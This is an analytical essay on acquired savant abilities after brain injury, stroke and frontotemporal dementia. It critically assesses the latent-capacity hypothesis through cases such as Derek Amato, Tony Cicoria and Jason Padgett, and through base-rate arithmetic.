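# Acquired savant abilities after brain injury and the latent-capacity hypothesis

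## Acquired savants and the claim that their abilities were latent

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which a person with a marked disability or a brain disorder also has a striking skill in one narrow area. Most savants show the skill in childhood, alongside autism or another developmental disability. A much smaller number are acquired savants, people whose skill reportedly appeared only after a head injury, a stroke, dementia or another brain disease. According to the latent-capacity hypothesis, the damage only released an ability that the person already had, and that perhaps everyone has.

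### Savant syndrome and its forms

Savant skills cluster in five areas, according to Treffert's *The savant syndrome* (2009): music, art, calendar calculation (naming the weekday of a given date), mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skill. The word "savant" covers a wide range of ability, which Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist who spent much of his career collecting cases, divided into three levels. The most common level, which he called splinter skills, involves memorising things like licence plates or sports trivia. "Talented" savants have a skill that stands out against their disability. "Prodigious" savants have a skill that would be remarkable even in someone without a disability, and Treffert guessed that fewer than 100 of them were alive in 2009.

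Estimates of how common savant syndrome is are based on surveys of parents and institutions. The usual figure of one in ten autistic children comes from a 1978 survey in which the parents of 5,400 autistic children reported special abilities in 531 of them. Another researcher put the rate as low as one or two in 200. A Finnish survey found about 1.4 savants per thousand people with intellectual disability. *An outline of savant syndrome* (Rudziński, 2024), a review of research from 2000 to 2022, still gives the one-in-ten and 1.4-per-thousand figures.

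The largest collection of cases is Treffert's registry. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) analysed 319 people in it. Congenital savants, 90% of the total, had the skill from birth or developed it in early childhood, together with a developmental disability. Acquired savants, the other 10% (32 people), were children or adults who had no such disability before a brain injury or disease, after which the skill emerged. Treffert reported in Scientific American's *Accidental Genius* that he had counted 91 acquired cases by 2018. Berit Brogaard, a philosopher at the University of Miami who has examined about ten such people, puts the number of confirmed cases worldwide below 50, according to Fitzgerald's *Studying Acquired Savant Syndrome May Increase Understanding of Creativity*.

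The counts probably differ because the people compiling them required different amounts of confirmation. Treffert and Rebedew relied on parents, caregivers, news stories and sometimes their own observation, and they say that nobody formally corroborated the reports. Their registry includes extrasensory perception, which a few parents listed as their child's main skill, with a warning that mentioning a report does not confirm it.

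Treffert later proposed a third form. In *The Sudden Savant*, Treffert and Ries (2021) describe eleven people who reported a burst of savant-like ability, mostly in art, with no injury and no disability. All eleven had written to Treffert's centre or responded to one of his articles, and they described themselves in an online survey. They are not strictly savants, because the term requires a disability, and Treffert and Ries suggest "sudden genius" as a better name. The definition also requires that the person had no earlier interest in the skill and that its onset had no apparent cause, but the survey answers fit these criteria only loosely. Three of the eleven had an earlier interest in the skill, and for one of them it had been the main hobby. Six named something that might have accompanied the onset, including sepsis, early dementia and a head injury 14 years before.

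### How the idea developed

Scientific accounts of savants go back to 1783, and the London physician John Langdon Down described ten in an 1887 lecture. The few reports of acquired cases came later. In 1923, the psychologist Blanche Minogue described a three-year-old who showed extraordinary musical ability after meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In 1980, the psychologist T. L. Brink reported superior mechanical skill in a nine-year-old boy after a bullet wound to the left side of the brain.

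Treffert assumed until the mid-1980s that all savants were born that way. He changed his mind after an exhibition by Alonzo Clemons, a sculptor with a serious intellectual disability who had suffered a brain injury at about age three, and began to look for similar cases. But Clemons and Minogue's patient are hard to use as evidence, because nobody can say how a three-year-old's musical or sculptural ability would have developed without the illness or the fall. Adults are better evidence because their later skills can be compared with what they could do before. In 1996 the neurologist Bruce Miller began to compile cases, eventually twelve, of older people who took up art or music for the first time while they had dementia.

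The general claim came from Allan Snyder of the University of Sydney, who argues in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009) that savant skills are "latent in us all". He thinks everyone's brain holds the raw sensory information that savants use, but a healthy brain keeps it out of awareness. Treffert reached a similar conclusion from his registry and wrote of an "inner savant" in each person.

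### The brain regions and diseases involved

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a left and a right hemisphere, each with four lobes. The frontal lobes support planning, self-restraint and the production of speech. The temporal lobes, at the sides, support hearing, memory and the understanding of meaning. The parietal lobes handle touch and space, and the occipital lobes, at the back, handle vision. The left anterior temporal lobe, the front part of the left temporal lobe, comes up most often in the savant literature and is important for word meanings and concepts. Treffert holds that this region and the underside of the frontal lobes normally inhibit the visual system. If so, damage to them would leave the visual system more active or more influential, an effect called disinhibition.

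The dementia cases come mainly from frontotemporal dementia (FTD), a group of diseases that destroy the frontal and temporal lobes. *The neural bases of frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia subtypes* (Ilchovska, Lockwood and colleagues, 2026) pooled brain-imaging studies of 8,057 patients to map which areas each type affects. About half of all FTD cases are the behavioural variant, which first changes personality and social conduct and damages the frontal lobes and deeper regions tied to emotion. The rest begin with language problems and are called primary progressive aphasia (aphasia is a loss of the ability to produce or understand language). In the semantic variant, people lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. The damage centres on the anterior temporal lobes on both sides, though in the classic form the left is worse affected. In the non-fluent variant,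 speech becomes effortful because of damage to frontal areas that control it. A logopenic variant causes trouble finding words and repeating sentences, but it usually stems from Alzheimer's disease.

### The argument for latency

Snyder calls the sudden appearance of savant skills in people with no history of them by far the most compelling argument that everyone has the skills. Neither he nor Treffert numbers the steps, but between them they rely on five premises:

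1. After damage to the brain, some people show an exceptional ability that they did not show before.
2. The ability appears too soon for them to have learned it.
3. Damage adds no information to a brain, so the ability was already there.
4. The healthy brain was suppressing it.
5. What holds for these people holds for everyone.

Researchers disagree about whether the abilities in premise 1 are "exceptional". Pamela Heaton, a psychologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, told Fitzgerald that she was not convinced the syndrome exists. She had once seen a conference presentation on an acquired savant whose work no art expert had judged. A patient who suddenly fills the house with paintings has changed, but if the paintings are ordinary, hidden talent isn't needed to explain them.

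Premise 2 depends on when the abilities began, and the evidence on timing is poor. Snyder cites observers of savants who say that the skills appear without training and do not seem to improve with practice. But ten of the eleven people in Treffert and Ries's survey reported that their ability grew over time, and four spent eight hours a day on it. Five said the compulsion took hold in less than a week, while for three it took between one and three months. The onset can be even less clear after head injuries. *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes* (2026), a series of patients with such injuries, describes new abilities in art, music, languages and comedy that may emerge months or years later, with an onset that is hard to determine.

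For premise 4, Snyder offers a reason why a brain would suppress something useful. He argues that once the brain has identified and labelled an object, it no longer needs the details that led to the label, and keeping them out of awareness speeds up decisions. Treffert instead proposes that after an injury, intact tissue becomes more active ("recruitment"), new connections form between regions ("rewiring"), and dormant capacity then emerges ("release"). The rewiring is a problem for the latency argument because an ability that depends on connections formed after the injury is at least partly new.

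The disinhibition hypothesis also predicts that some region will be more active than normal. Ilchovska and colleagues found no region where patients consistently had more tissue or activity than healthy people. This is weak evidence against disinhibition, because hardly any of those patients can have had a new talent. *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) found that only 17 of 689 patients with FTD and related disorders had taken up visual art or markedly changed how they practised it.

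That rarity is also the obvious objection to premise 5. If everyone has the ability and damage releases it, more damaged brains should show it. A defender can answer that the damage has to hit the right place and spare the rest, which will not happen often. Snyder adds that savants in every culture arrive at the same few unusual abilities, which would be a strange coincidence unless everyone had those abilities. This argument has some force, but drawing, piano and calendars are also things that one person can pursue alone for hours with cheap materials, and a narrow, obsessive interest would tend to settle on them whether or not the abilities were latent.

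### Four things "latent" can mean

People who say that an ability was latent may mean quite different things. The most modest claim about what was latent is that the brain held **stored information that the person could not use**. This is the core of Snyder's theory, in which savants have access to detail that other people process without noticing. In support, he cites a drawing exercise in which a face is easier to draw upside down because turning it over hides its meaning, though he did not test this himself. If this is true, the improvement must come from how the person uses what is in view, since the lines and the person's manual skill are the same either way up. That would be decent evidence for unused information but much weaker evidence for latent artistic skill. The picture stays in view throughout, so the exercise does not show that anyone could draw the face from memory, as some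 savants do, and a person whose copying improves may still copy badly.

A stronger claim is that the person had **a complete skill that something blocked**. Some people with severe aphasia after a stroke can barely speak a sentence but can sing the words of songs they know, so the words and the mouth movements must have survived. These people spoke and sang for decades before the stroke, though, while an acquired savant's case is striking because there is no such history. The damage in aphasia also creates the block, whereas the savant's injury is supposed to remove it. Even the surviving skill is limited, since a person who can sing a familiar verse may be unable to sing a request for a glass of water.

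"Latent" can also mean a readiness to learn fast, with no part of the skill in place yet. Calendar calculation illustrates this best. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information, Not Only by Exposure to Oral Language* describes autistic children who pick up the rules without any explicit procedure, but only after seeing a limited number of calendars. Treffert suggests that savants "know things" they never learned and that this knowledge is somehow inherited. People could conceivably inherit a feel for pitch or pattern, but not the rule for leap years, which is a human convention.

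Orlando Serrell, one of Treffert's own cases, was knocked unconscious by a baseball at the age of ten and can reportedly recall the weather on every day since. The injury cannot have released these memories, because the weather he recalls came after it. It could only have changed how he took in or kept new memories.

The last sense of "latent" is **an interest that the person never pursued**. The person could always have learned the skill at an ordinary pace but never did, and the damage supplied the drive or removed an inhibition about trying. Of the 17 patients whom Friedberg and colleagues identified, eight were new to visual art, seven had some past interest in art, and two were already artists whose style changed. In this sense, premise 5 is almost trivially true, because nearly everyone has interests they never pursued.

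Derek Amato's case is hard for all of these explanations because he had never touched a piano before his injury. A few days after a concussion, Amato, a corporate sales director, sat down at a friend's keyboard and, by his own account, played complex chords and melodies for about five hours. He is least likely to have had a complete but latent piano skill, because playing requires knowing where the notes lie and how far the hand must travel to reach them, and he had never had occasion to learn this. But he had heard music for almost forty years and had dabbled in guitar and drums as a boy, so he could well have already stored melodies, rhythms and a sense of which chord comes next. He might have learned the rest quickly, and playing for five hours on the first day suggests an unusual drive. Brogaard, who examined him, has no doubt that he played after the injury and not before. She also says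 that nobody knows how much of his ability came from a sudden obsession and the time to cultivate it.

### What follows if damage adds no information

Premise 3 is hard to deny in itself. A blow to the head is more or less random with respect to music, so it cannot be the source of the order in a well-played piece. Proponents of the latency argument infer that this order came from the brain as it was before the injury. But what a person can do when tested depends on what they had already, what the damage changed, and what they have learned since. Premise 3 rules out only the damage as a source of knowledge, so the order could also have come from learning after the injury.

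The amount of learning can be large. One woman in Treffert and Ries's series woke one night with an urgent need to draw triangles, drew compulsively for three days, and had finished 15 pieces within three months. She came to spend about eight hours a day on art, on top of her job as an estate agent. At that rate, she would practise for more than 700 hours in three months, which would take an adult student about four years at half an hour a day. To someone who first sees the work after those three months, the skill seems to have come from nowhere, though it may have come from practice.

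Unless someone has ruled out practice, the premise supports only the two weaker readings, that the person was ready to learn quickly or had an interest they had not pursued. Neither gives any reason to believe that the person already had the finished skill before the injury. A change in the brain that makes an adult learn faster or work harder would still be worth understanding.

Someone who performs well without having had time to practise must be drawing on something they already had, though this could be either raw material or a whole skill. Another of Treffert and Ries's participants, a 28-year-old lawyer, could play simple popular songs by rote. One day, at a piano in a shopping mall, he suddenly grasped how scales and chords fit together, and when he looked up music theory he found that he knew most of it. The songs he remembered already contained those regularities, so his story fits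 well with the idea that stored information became usable all at once. However, he could already play a little, and no injury was involved.

### Observations that would tell them apart

The four readings predict different things, at least for an idealised case in which someone tests the person early and often.

| What was latent | First attempt, before any practice | Progress per hour of practice | If the brain recovers |
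| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored information | Better, but only with material the person has met before | Ordinary | The gain disappears |
| A complete, blocked skill | Close to the final level | Little left to gain | The skill disappears |
| Readiness to learn fast | Poor | Faster than in comparable people | Learning slows, but the person keeps what they learned |
| An interest never pursued | Poor | Ordinary, over far more hours | The person may stop, but can still perform when asked |

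The last column matters because Snyder points to acquired skills that diminished as patients recovered from their illness. If a skill truly vanishes, that favours suppression over learning as the explanation, since recovery does not normally erase learned skills. But a patient who has lost the urge to play the piano looks much the same as one who has lost the ability, so someone has to ask the patient to play to find out which it is.

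Treffert and Ries report one case that fits the latent-capacity hypothesis well. A man who had lived in West Germany for 25 months but could speak only a few basic phrases of German found himself conversing fluently for 15 or 20 minutes, until he began to wonder how he was doing it and permanently lost the ability. He could certainly have absorbed a great deal of German in two years among its speakers. However, the account rests on his own recollection, and Treffert and Ries left him out of their eleven cases because the ability did not last.

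A more direct test would use material that nobody could have stored, such as a keyboard with its notes reassigned or an invented calendar with months of unfamiliar lengths. A previously blocked piano skill would be nearly useless on the reassigned keyboard, but a person who had become a fast learner should still master it sooner than people with the same musical background and hours of practice.

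A baseline is harder to obtain. Brogaard says that without brain scans from before Amato's accident, just after it and in the years since, nobody can be sure that the concussion changed his brain in a way that led to his piano playing. Assessing the change in his playing would also require a baseline, but people seldom record someone who does not play the piano.

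## Cases after head injury and stroke

The first two premises of the latency argument are claims about what happened to particular people. To check them, a researcher would want to know what each person could do before the injury and to have a qualified examiner test the new ability soon after it appeared. The published accounts of the five best-known acquired savants all fall short of this in different ways.

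### Two pianists

Amato's story is the best evidence for premise 2 because he says he played well on the first day. According to Susan Fitzgerald, he took his mother to a music shop on the second day and turned on a digital piano. She began to cry after a couple of minutes, and when the clerk asked how long he had been playing, Amato answered, "About the last eight hours of my life." Fitzgerald mentions no recording of these sessions, so the claim that he played well from the start depends on the memories of people who were astonished at the time.

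Accounts of Amato's musical ability before his injury differ. Treffert wrote in Scientific American that Amato had "no special interest or skill in music". But according to Reader's Digest's *How Traumatic Brain Injuries Can Unleash Extraordinary Hidden Talents*, he had fooled around with instruments in high school and learned to play "a decent rhythm guitar". Rhythm guitar consists mostly of chord progressions, which also work on a piano, so Amato already had some musical knowledge he could use there.

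For NPR's *Stroke of Genius* (2016), sceptical journalists brought Amato into a studio and asked him to play. They found his improvisations beautiful, but he could not read music or play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". This counts against the idea that he had a complete but blocked piano skill, which would have let him pick out a nursery rhyme, and against the idea that he gained access to all the melodies he had ever heard. Improvisation is a forgiving test, because the player can stay with patterns that suit his hands and nobody else knows which notes he meant to play. According to Reader's Digest, Amato knew he was not as good as the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk.

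The medical evidence is also limited. Brogaard saw white spots in the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobes) on Amato's scans and interpreted them as scars from a concussion. But Amato had suffered several concussions when he was younger, and the spots could date from any of them. Treffert told Amato that he undoubtedly had acquired musical savant syndrome, but Treffert based this on phone and video calls and never examined him in person.

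Tony Cicoria, an orthopaedic surgeon in upstate New York, took up the piano after lightning struck him through a pay phone in 1994, when he was 42. He may have had a brief cardiac arrest, and he had mild memory problems for about a month, but neurological tests showed nothing grossly wrong. Then, over two or three days, he developed an "insatiable desire to listen to piano music", as he told the neurologist Oliver Sacks in *A lightning strike caused a man to discover Chopin*. He had taken a few piano lessons as a boy without much interest, and had mostly listened to rock.

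Cicoria bought recordings and sheet music of Chopin and began teaching himself on a piano that a babysitter was storing at his house. He said he could hardly read the music and could barely play. About twelve years later he made his debut at a music retreat for students, amateurs and young professionals, playing a Chopin scherzo and a piece of his own. A listener praised his "great passion, great brio". Sacks thought Cicoria played with at least "creditable skill" and called this astounding for someone who had taught himself from the age of 42.

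This case does not support premise 2. Cicoria played poorly at first and took years to become skilled. Even an hour of practice a day over twelve years would have come to more than 4,000 hours. The craving did come suddenly, and it was followed by original music that he heard first in a dream and then whenever he sat down to practise. At first he could barely write it down. Practice explains the dream music less well than it explains his playing, but many people hear tunes in their heads, and few of them spend twelve years learning to play them. Sacks assumed that Cicoria's brain had reorganised itself in the weeks after the strike. Cicoria agreed that newer tests might show how, but later decided against having them.

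### Dates, shapes and animals

Orlando Serrell was a boy when a baseball hit the left side of his head and knocked him out in August 1979. He did not tell his parents and saw no doctor, so there is no medical record of the injury. After a long headache passed, he noticed that he could name the weekday of any date since the accident. Because the dates begin with the accident, he had only about thirty to know in the first month, and one more each day after that. If he had begun to pay close attention to the date, he could have learned each weekday as it came, without a sudden leap in ability.

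Treffert disagrees. He writes that brain scans at Columbia University Medical Center confirmed that Serrell calculates unconsciously and has not memorised the calendar. A scan can show which regions are active during a task, but identifying the method a person is using requires a further inference. The limited range of dates also suggests that Serrell relies on memory. Within the twentieth century the calendar repeats every 28 years, so 1951 has the same weekdays as 1979. Someone who calculates should manage both years equally well, while someone who remembers the days he has lived through would manage only 1979. Treffert does not mention anyone asking Serrell about dates before the accident, which would be a simple way to test this. He does report that Serrell's memory has improved over the years and that he now recalls the smallest details of each day.

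Jason Padgett, a college dropout who sold futons in Washington State, suffered a severe concussion when two men beat and robbed him in 2002. Afterwards he began to see "images" and sketch them. Other people told him that his repeating, self-similar patterns were fractals. He describes himself as "math-averse" before the attack, and he later took advanced mathematics courses to understand what he was drawing. The injury seems to have given him unusual visual experiences and a strong interest in them, but his need for the courses suggests that he learned the mathematics by studying and that the injury did not release it.

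Researchers have studied Padgett's perception more closely than his mathematics. Brogaard, Vanni and Silvanto (2013), in *Seeing mathematics*, call him patient JP and report that he has an exceptional ability to draw complex geometrical images by hand. He also has acquired synaesthesia, in which one kind of experience sets off another. Mathematical formulas and objects appear to him as geometrical figures, and he sees smooth curves as made up of separate straight lines. In one of two investigations they call preliminary, they scanned his brain with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, while he looked at formulas. Formulas that gave him images produced larger responses in the left temporal, parietal and frontal lobes than formulas that did not.

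The scans make it more believable that Padgett's images are real experiences, but they compare his responses to different formulas, not his brain with other people's or with its state before the attack. The results also fit poorly with Treffert's usual account of acquired savants, in which an injury, most often to the left hemisphere, is followed by increased activity in intact tissue, often in the right. Brogaard and colleagues found the activity tied to Padgett's images only in the left hemisphere. His is the most carefully examined of the famous cases, but one patient cannot settle the matter, and a synaesthetic response to a formula is not the same as a talent for drawing.

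Of the people in these cases, Alonzo Clemons has the strongest claim to exceptional work. He can look at a photograph of a horse and model it in three dimensions in less than half an hour, with every muscle and tendon in place. Treffert and Rebedew report that he exhibited 30 bronze sculptures in Denver in 1984. But he was only about three when he fell and injured his head, and all that is known of his earlier abilities is that he seemed to learn quickly. Treffert is impressed that Clemons, who had no training, knew "instinctively" how to build an armature, the internal frame that holds up a sculpture. A less mysterious explanation is that Clemons spent years modelling animals in soft materials, including kitchen shortening, often saw their legs buckle, and looked for something to stiffen them.

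### Patients in the medical journals

The cases in medical journals include scans and test scores, which the famous cases mostly lack. Rima Abou-Khalil and Lealani Mae Acosta described one such case in the journal Neurocase. The patient was a 66-year-old music teacher, formerly a performer and composer, who was thrown about nine metres in a motorcycle crash in 2021. According to Live Science's *Musician's head injury triggered rare synesthesia, causing him to 'see' music*, he had bleeding on the surface of the brain that did not need surgery, and he went home after three days. After the crash, he saw music in his mind as written notation when he listened to it and could name the chords by ear, both for the first time. He also felt compelled to compose, mostly between midnight and four in the morning.

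An online test battery confirmed the synaesthesia and, as Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported, showed that he had perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference note. Nobody had tested his pitch before the crash. His memory and attention problems cleared up within three months and his compulsion to compose within four. The synaesthesia also faded as he recovered. Abou-Khalil and Acosta do not claim to know that the injury caused the changes.

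The patient is almost certainly Edward Freytag, a Tennessee percussionist whom Sadie Dingfelder profiled in The New York Times Magazine in November 2026. The case report does not name him, but the patient and Freytag both had the unusual experience of composing music and later having no memory of doing so. The patient wrote a piece for ensemble, according to Acosta's conference abstract about him, *New-onset Synesthesia and Heightened Creativity in a Musician after Traumatic Brain Injury*. Brendan Fitzgerald's *The Brain Injury That Made Edward Freytag A Musical Genius* (2026) reports that Freytag found a file called "Brain Bleed" on his computer about a month after a motorcycle accident. It held more than 50 pages of scored music under his name, none of which he recognised, and his wife had to tell him that he had written it.

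Freytag was an accomplished musician long before the crash. Mapex Drums' *Edward Freytag*, a sponsor's biography, lists two music degrees, work with the Chattanooga and Knoxville symphony orchestras, and performances with Dizzy Gillespie and Aretha Franklin. Row-Loff Productions' *Edward Freytag* credits him with many published percussion ensembles and solos, so composing was not new to him. He and his wife called the forgotten piece "interesting and bizarre" but did not describe it as better than his earlier work.

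The notation and the chord names are more interesting, because a person can see a chord written out on hearing it only if they already know how it looks on paper. Freytag had spent decades reading and writing music. His case fits the modest reading of latency well, since information he had stored became easier to use for a few months and the effect faded as his brain healed. It is much weaker evidence that a blow to the head could do the same for a person who cannot read music.

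*Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* (Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 40-year-old man who had a severe brain injury in an all-terrain vehicle accident. MRI showed dead, softened tissue in the lower part of both frontal lobes and in the left anterior temporal lobe, almost exactly where Treffert's theory requires damage. Starting a few months after the accident, and increasingly over three years, he took up painting, graphic art, singing, composing, poetry and rap. He also started a radio talk show, became interested in philosophy and religion, and cooked elaborate meals with exotic ingredients.

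The evidence that he was good at these things is weak. His physician judged eight new paintings "remarkably outstanding", and the patient and his wife vouched for the cooking. The claim that he had never practised any of these arts was his own. The range is also odd for a released skill, because painting, rapping and cooking have little in common, though a person with new energy and fewer inhibitions might try all three. Questionnaires showed disinhibited behaviour and Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome, a cluster of traits that includes compulsive writing and heightened religious and philosophical concerns. Kunadia and colleagues attribute his abilities to extensive reorganisation of the brain, especially in the right hemisphere. But the only scan of brain activity they describe showed reduced activity in several frontal and temporal areas, including one on the right, and they mention no increases.

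Michael Hoffmann, one of Kunadia's co-authors, also led *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, so the two publications may share patients. The study covers 73 people with brain injuries, many of them combat veterans, whom doctors had referred to a cognitive neurology clinic. Hoffmann and his colleagues describe "superlative" abilities in nine of them, including visual art, poetry, stand-up comedy, fluency in five languages, a book in a new language made with the help of AI, and clairvoyance. Some patients had produced paintings or published books, while others only reported their abilities. The study had no comparison group. The researchers recognised no obvious savant syndrome in any of the 73.

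Stroke has produced fewer well-known cases. Treffert's registry includes Tommy McHugh, a Liverpool builder who began to write and paint constantly after a haemorrhage inside his skull in 2001. Abou-Khalil and Acosta found only one earlier report of synaesthesia and heightened creativity occurring together. It described a woman who felt compelled to paint after a stroke, and whose nerve pain changed with the colours she used. Both accounts describe an urge to make art more than exceptional artistic ability.

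### How the stories grow

Some of the later scientific literature omits Cicoria's boyhood piano lessons. Iacono and Feltis (2025), in *The intersection of near-death experiences (NDEs) and traumatic brain injury (TBI)*, write that he began composing complex piano pieces "despite having no prior musical training or significant interest". They also present him as a case of traumatic brain injury, which they define as structural trauma from causes such as falls, vehicle accidents and blows. Cicoria's injury was an electric shock, possibly with a cardiac arrest, and nobody found structural damage to his brain.

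Iacono and Feltis leave out both Cicoria's few childhood lessons and his years of teaching himself. The lessons would not explain how he could play a Chopin scherzo, but the omissions matter because premise 1 requires that he had no earlier ability and premise 2 that he had no time to learn. A reader who knows only this version would take his case as good evidence for both premises.

Journalists have also exaggerated the other cases. The New Statesman (2015) wrote that Padgett's synaesthesia let him "calculate any sum faster than a calculator". Brogaard and colleagues studied his drawing and his response to formulas, neither of which involves fast arithmetic. In Vice's *A Half Deaf Guy Had a Head Injury*, Amato "literally became a virtuoso piano player in an instant", which is hard to reconcile with his difficulty with "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". According to the headline of the Freytag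 profile, the injury made him a musical genius, but he had already been a professional musician for decades.

These changes all exaggerate the transformation by making the person start with less ability, end up with more, or gain it faster. They make a better story than a surgeon who takes up the piano again and practises for twelve years. But errors in the same direction do not cancel out when someone collects many cases, so a large collection of retold stories can be less reliable than a single careful account.

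### What Treffert and his critics make of the cases

Treffert found the evidence persuasive. He and Rebedew thought their registry reports "appeared reliable" and noted that videos or other documents often supported them. In *Scientific American*, he called acquired savantism "strong evidence that a deep well of brain potential resides within us all". He spoke more loosely in PBS's *Mystery of the Savant Brain*, describing an ability that suddenly appears "which was never there before". He presumably meant that nobody had seen the ability before, which doesn't establish that it was absent.

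Heaton also questions whether obsessive drawing after brain damage should count as savantism if nobody considers how good the drawings are, and she complains that people use the term in different ways. She rejects the idea that damage to one side of the brain could free a musical talent on the other, because music has sensory, perceptual, structural and emotional aspects, is linked with movement, and draws on the whole brain. Bernard Bendok, a neurosurgeon at the Mayo Clinic with an interest in music and the brain, told Susan Fitzgerald that he had never had a brain-injured patient who suddenly became a virtuoso. He thinks most of what people call talent is years of deliberate work.

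Miller, who compiled the dementia cases, is more sympathetic to the people who sometimes email him to report a burst of creativity after a head injury, partly because he has seen something similar in his own patients. He attributes some of the new skill to obsessive practice and some to rewiring in the brain.

Heaton's objection about quality is strong against the patient described by Kunadia and colleagues but weak against Clemons, whose sculptures anyone can inspect. The people who produced the best work are not those with the best baselines, which is a problem for Treffert. Clemons is an outstanding sculptor, but there is almost no baseline from before his injury. Cicoria has a clear baseline, but his playing was creditable rather than outstanding. Amato comes closest to having both, but nobody tested his early playing.

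Brogaard, a sympathetic examiner, has evaluated roughly ten people with stories like Amato's and thinks that five of them fit acquired savant syndrome. If the same proportion held for the 91 cases that Treffert had counted by 2018, about 45 would remain, which is close to her own figure of fewer than 50.

### Could coincidence produce these cases?

Some people take up painting or music suddenly and intensely without any injury. Head injuries are also very common, so such an interest will occasionally begin after one by chance. We can estimate how often to expect this with simple arithmetic, though the inputs are rough.

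Hoffmann and his colleagues give a figure of 55.9 million mild head injuries worldwide. They do not state the period, but the number is in line with common estimates for a single year. At that yearly rate, there would have been about 1.9 billion injuries in the 34 years between 1984, when Treffert's registry began, and 2018. If people connect a new ability with an injury when it appears within three months, the expected number of coincidences is 1.9 billion, times a quarter of a year, times the yearly rate at which adults suddenly develop a striking new ability for unrelated reasons. Nobody has measured this last rate, so the table gives results for three possible values.

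| Assumed yearly rate of sudden new ability | Coincidences expected, 1984–2018 | Share that would have to reach Treffert to give 91 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 adults | About 4,750 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 475 | 19% |
| 1 in 10 million | About 48 | Impossible: too few |

Chance could account for every case if the rate is near the first value, even if almost all such cases went unreported, but not if the rate is at the last value. The calculation treats all 91 cases as head injuries, although some followed strokes or dementia, so it slightly overstates how many head injury cases chance would have to explain.

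If the reports of Treffert and Ries's eleven "sudden savants" are accurate, savant abilities can appear without a brain injury. This makes it harder to be sure that an injury caused the abilities in people who had one. The boundary between cases with and without an injury is also arbitrary. Treffert and Ries included a person who had a head injury 14 years earlier among their eleven, while Hoffmann and his colleagues attributed some abilities to brain injuries that were decades old.

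Comparing cases with and without injury gives a good reason to think that injury is the cause. At any moment, about 14 million people, or roughly one in 570, are within three months of a mild head injury. If injuries made no difference, there should be about 570 uninjured sudden savants for every injured one. Treffert knew of 91 acquired cases but described only eleven sudden cases without injury, so injured people appear to be greatly overrepresented.

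However, the excess depends on how the cases came to light. Treffert and Rebedew removed 44 people from their registry because they had no disability. This rule would have excluded any sudden savant who had written in. Unlike other new painters, a person who takes up painting after a concussion also has a reason to look for an explanation. Within days of his injury, Amato searched online for terms such as "gifted" and "head trauma" and found Treffert. Many people replied when Treffert published a blog post about sudden savants in 2018, and three of them were among the eleven. He might have collected far more such stories if he had spent 34 years asking for them.

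The number of known cases is therefore poor evidence that injuries cause new abilities, but the timing within single cases is better evidence. A chance onset could fall on any day in the three months, so an onset within the first week would be a more striking coincidence than one in the tenth. Amato began to play within about a week, and Freytag had written his 50 pages within about a month, while he still had other symptoms of the injury. The injury probably changed something in both cases, but it could have changed drive, perception or memory without releasing a finished skill.

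### Why so few, if everyone has the ability?

Dividing 1.9 billion injuries by 91 cases gives about one acquired savant for every 21 million mild head injuries. Treffert surely missed most cases. But even if he heard of only one in a hundred, the rate would be one in 210,000, which is very low for an ability that everyone is supposed to have.

Hoffmann and his colleagues note that head injuries most often damage the lower frontal lobes and the anterior temporal lobes, the regions that Treffert thinks hold the visual system back. The usual explanation for why so few patients become savants, that the damage must be in the right place, therefore doesn't easily explain their rarity after head injury. In Hoffmann's clinic, 68 of the 73 patients met the criteria for a frontotemporal disorder, and none was an obvious savant. Defenders of the latent-capacity hypothesis can still argue that the damage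 must fall mainly on the left and spare the rest of the brain. Most of these patients had abnormal scans, most commonly with widespread damage to nerve fibres, so they may not be a fair test.

Another possibility is that many people gain an ability and never notice. Amato discovered his because a friend had a keyboard, and someone with a new gift for sculpture might never pick up clay. This would explain some of the shortage of reported cases in music and sculpture. It is a weaker explanation for the shortage in drawing and calendar calculation, because pencils and calendars are everywhere and people recovering from a head injury often have free time.

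A looser definition produces many more cases. Nine of Hoffmann's 73 patients had "superlative" abilities, and if the same proportion held for all mild head injuries, there would be almost seven million such people every year. Patients referred to a specialist clinic are not typical, so this figure is not a reliable estimate, but it shows how much the number of cases depends on the threshold. New abilities after injury may be fairly common if the threshold is low, but hidden genius isn't needed to explain them. Cases that meet a high threshold are so rare that we may learn from them about a few unusual people rather than about everyone.

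## New artistic activity in frontotemporal dementia

Memory clinics keep records on every patient they examine, including those who never take up art, so their doctors can calculate what share of patients do. Nobody could do this with Treffert's registry. Studies from such clinics are the best systematic evidence for premise 1, that some people first show an exceptional ability after brain damage.

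Cases of new artistic activity in frontotemporal dementia are better evidence for a change in behaviour than for an exceptional ability. A patient may produce more art than before, work in a different style, become more skilled or have ideas that few other people would have. Researchers often call any of these changes "creativity", but one can occur without the others.

### Bruce Miller's painters

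*Enhanced artistic creativity with temporal lobe degeneration* (Miller, Ponton and colleagues, 1996) describes three patients who became accomplished painters after developing frontotemporal dementia. One was a successful businessman with no earlier interest in art, who began to paint at 56, when he started to have what he called "open" and "closed" periods. Lights and sounds were painfully intense during closed periods and made him euphoric during open ones, and he painted the images that came to him in both. Two years later he was repeating himself, forgetting the names of things, shoplifting and insulting strangers.

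At first he painted brightly coloured shapes and drew quickly. Over the next decade his drawing grew more precise, until he was spending hours on a single line. He won awards at local art shows between the ages of 63 and 66. His work began to deteriorate at 67, and by 68 he was drawing bizarre doll-like figures. At 68 he could think of only two words beginning with D, but he produced 17 different designs on a similar drawing test, a result that Miller and his colleagues rated as superior.

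Awards at local shows are a modest standard, but they are evidence of skill from outside the clinic, which most other patients in this literature lack. The businessman's case is therefore decent evidence for premise 1, but poor evidence for premise 2, that the ability appears too soon for the person to have learned it, because he improved gradually over ten years. If the disease had unblocked a complete skill, that skill should have been visible in his first pictures. His scan also fits poorly with theories that emphasise damage on the left, because blood flow was low in both temporal lobes but lower in the right.

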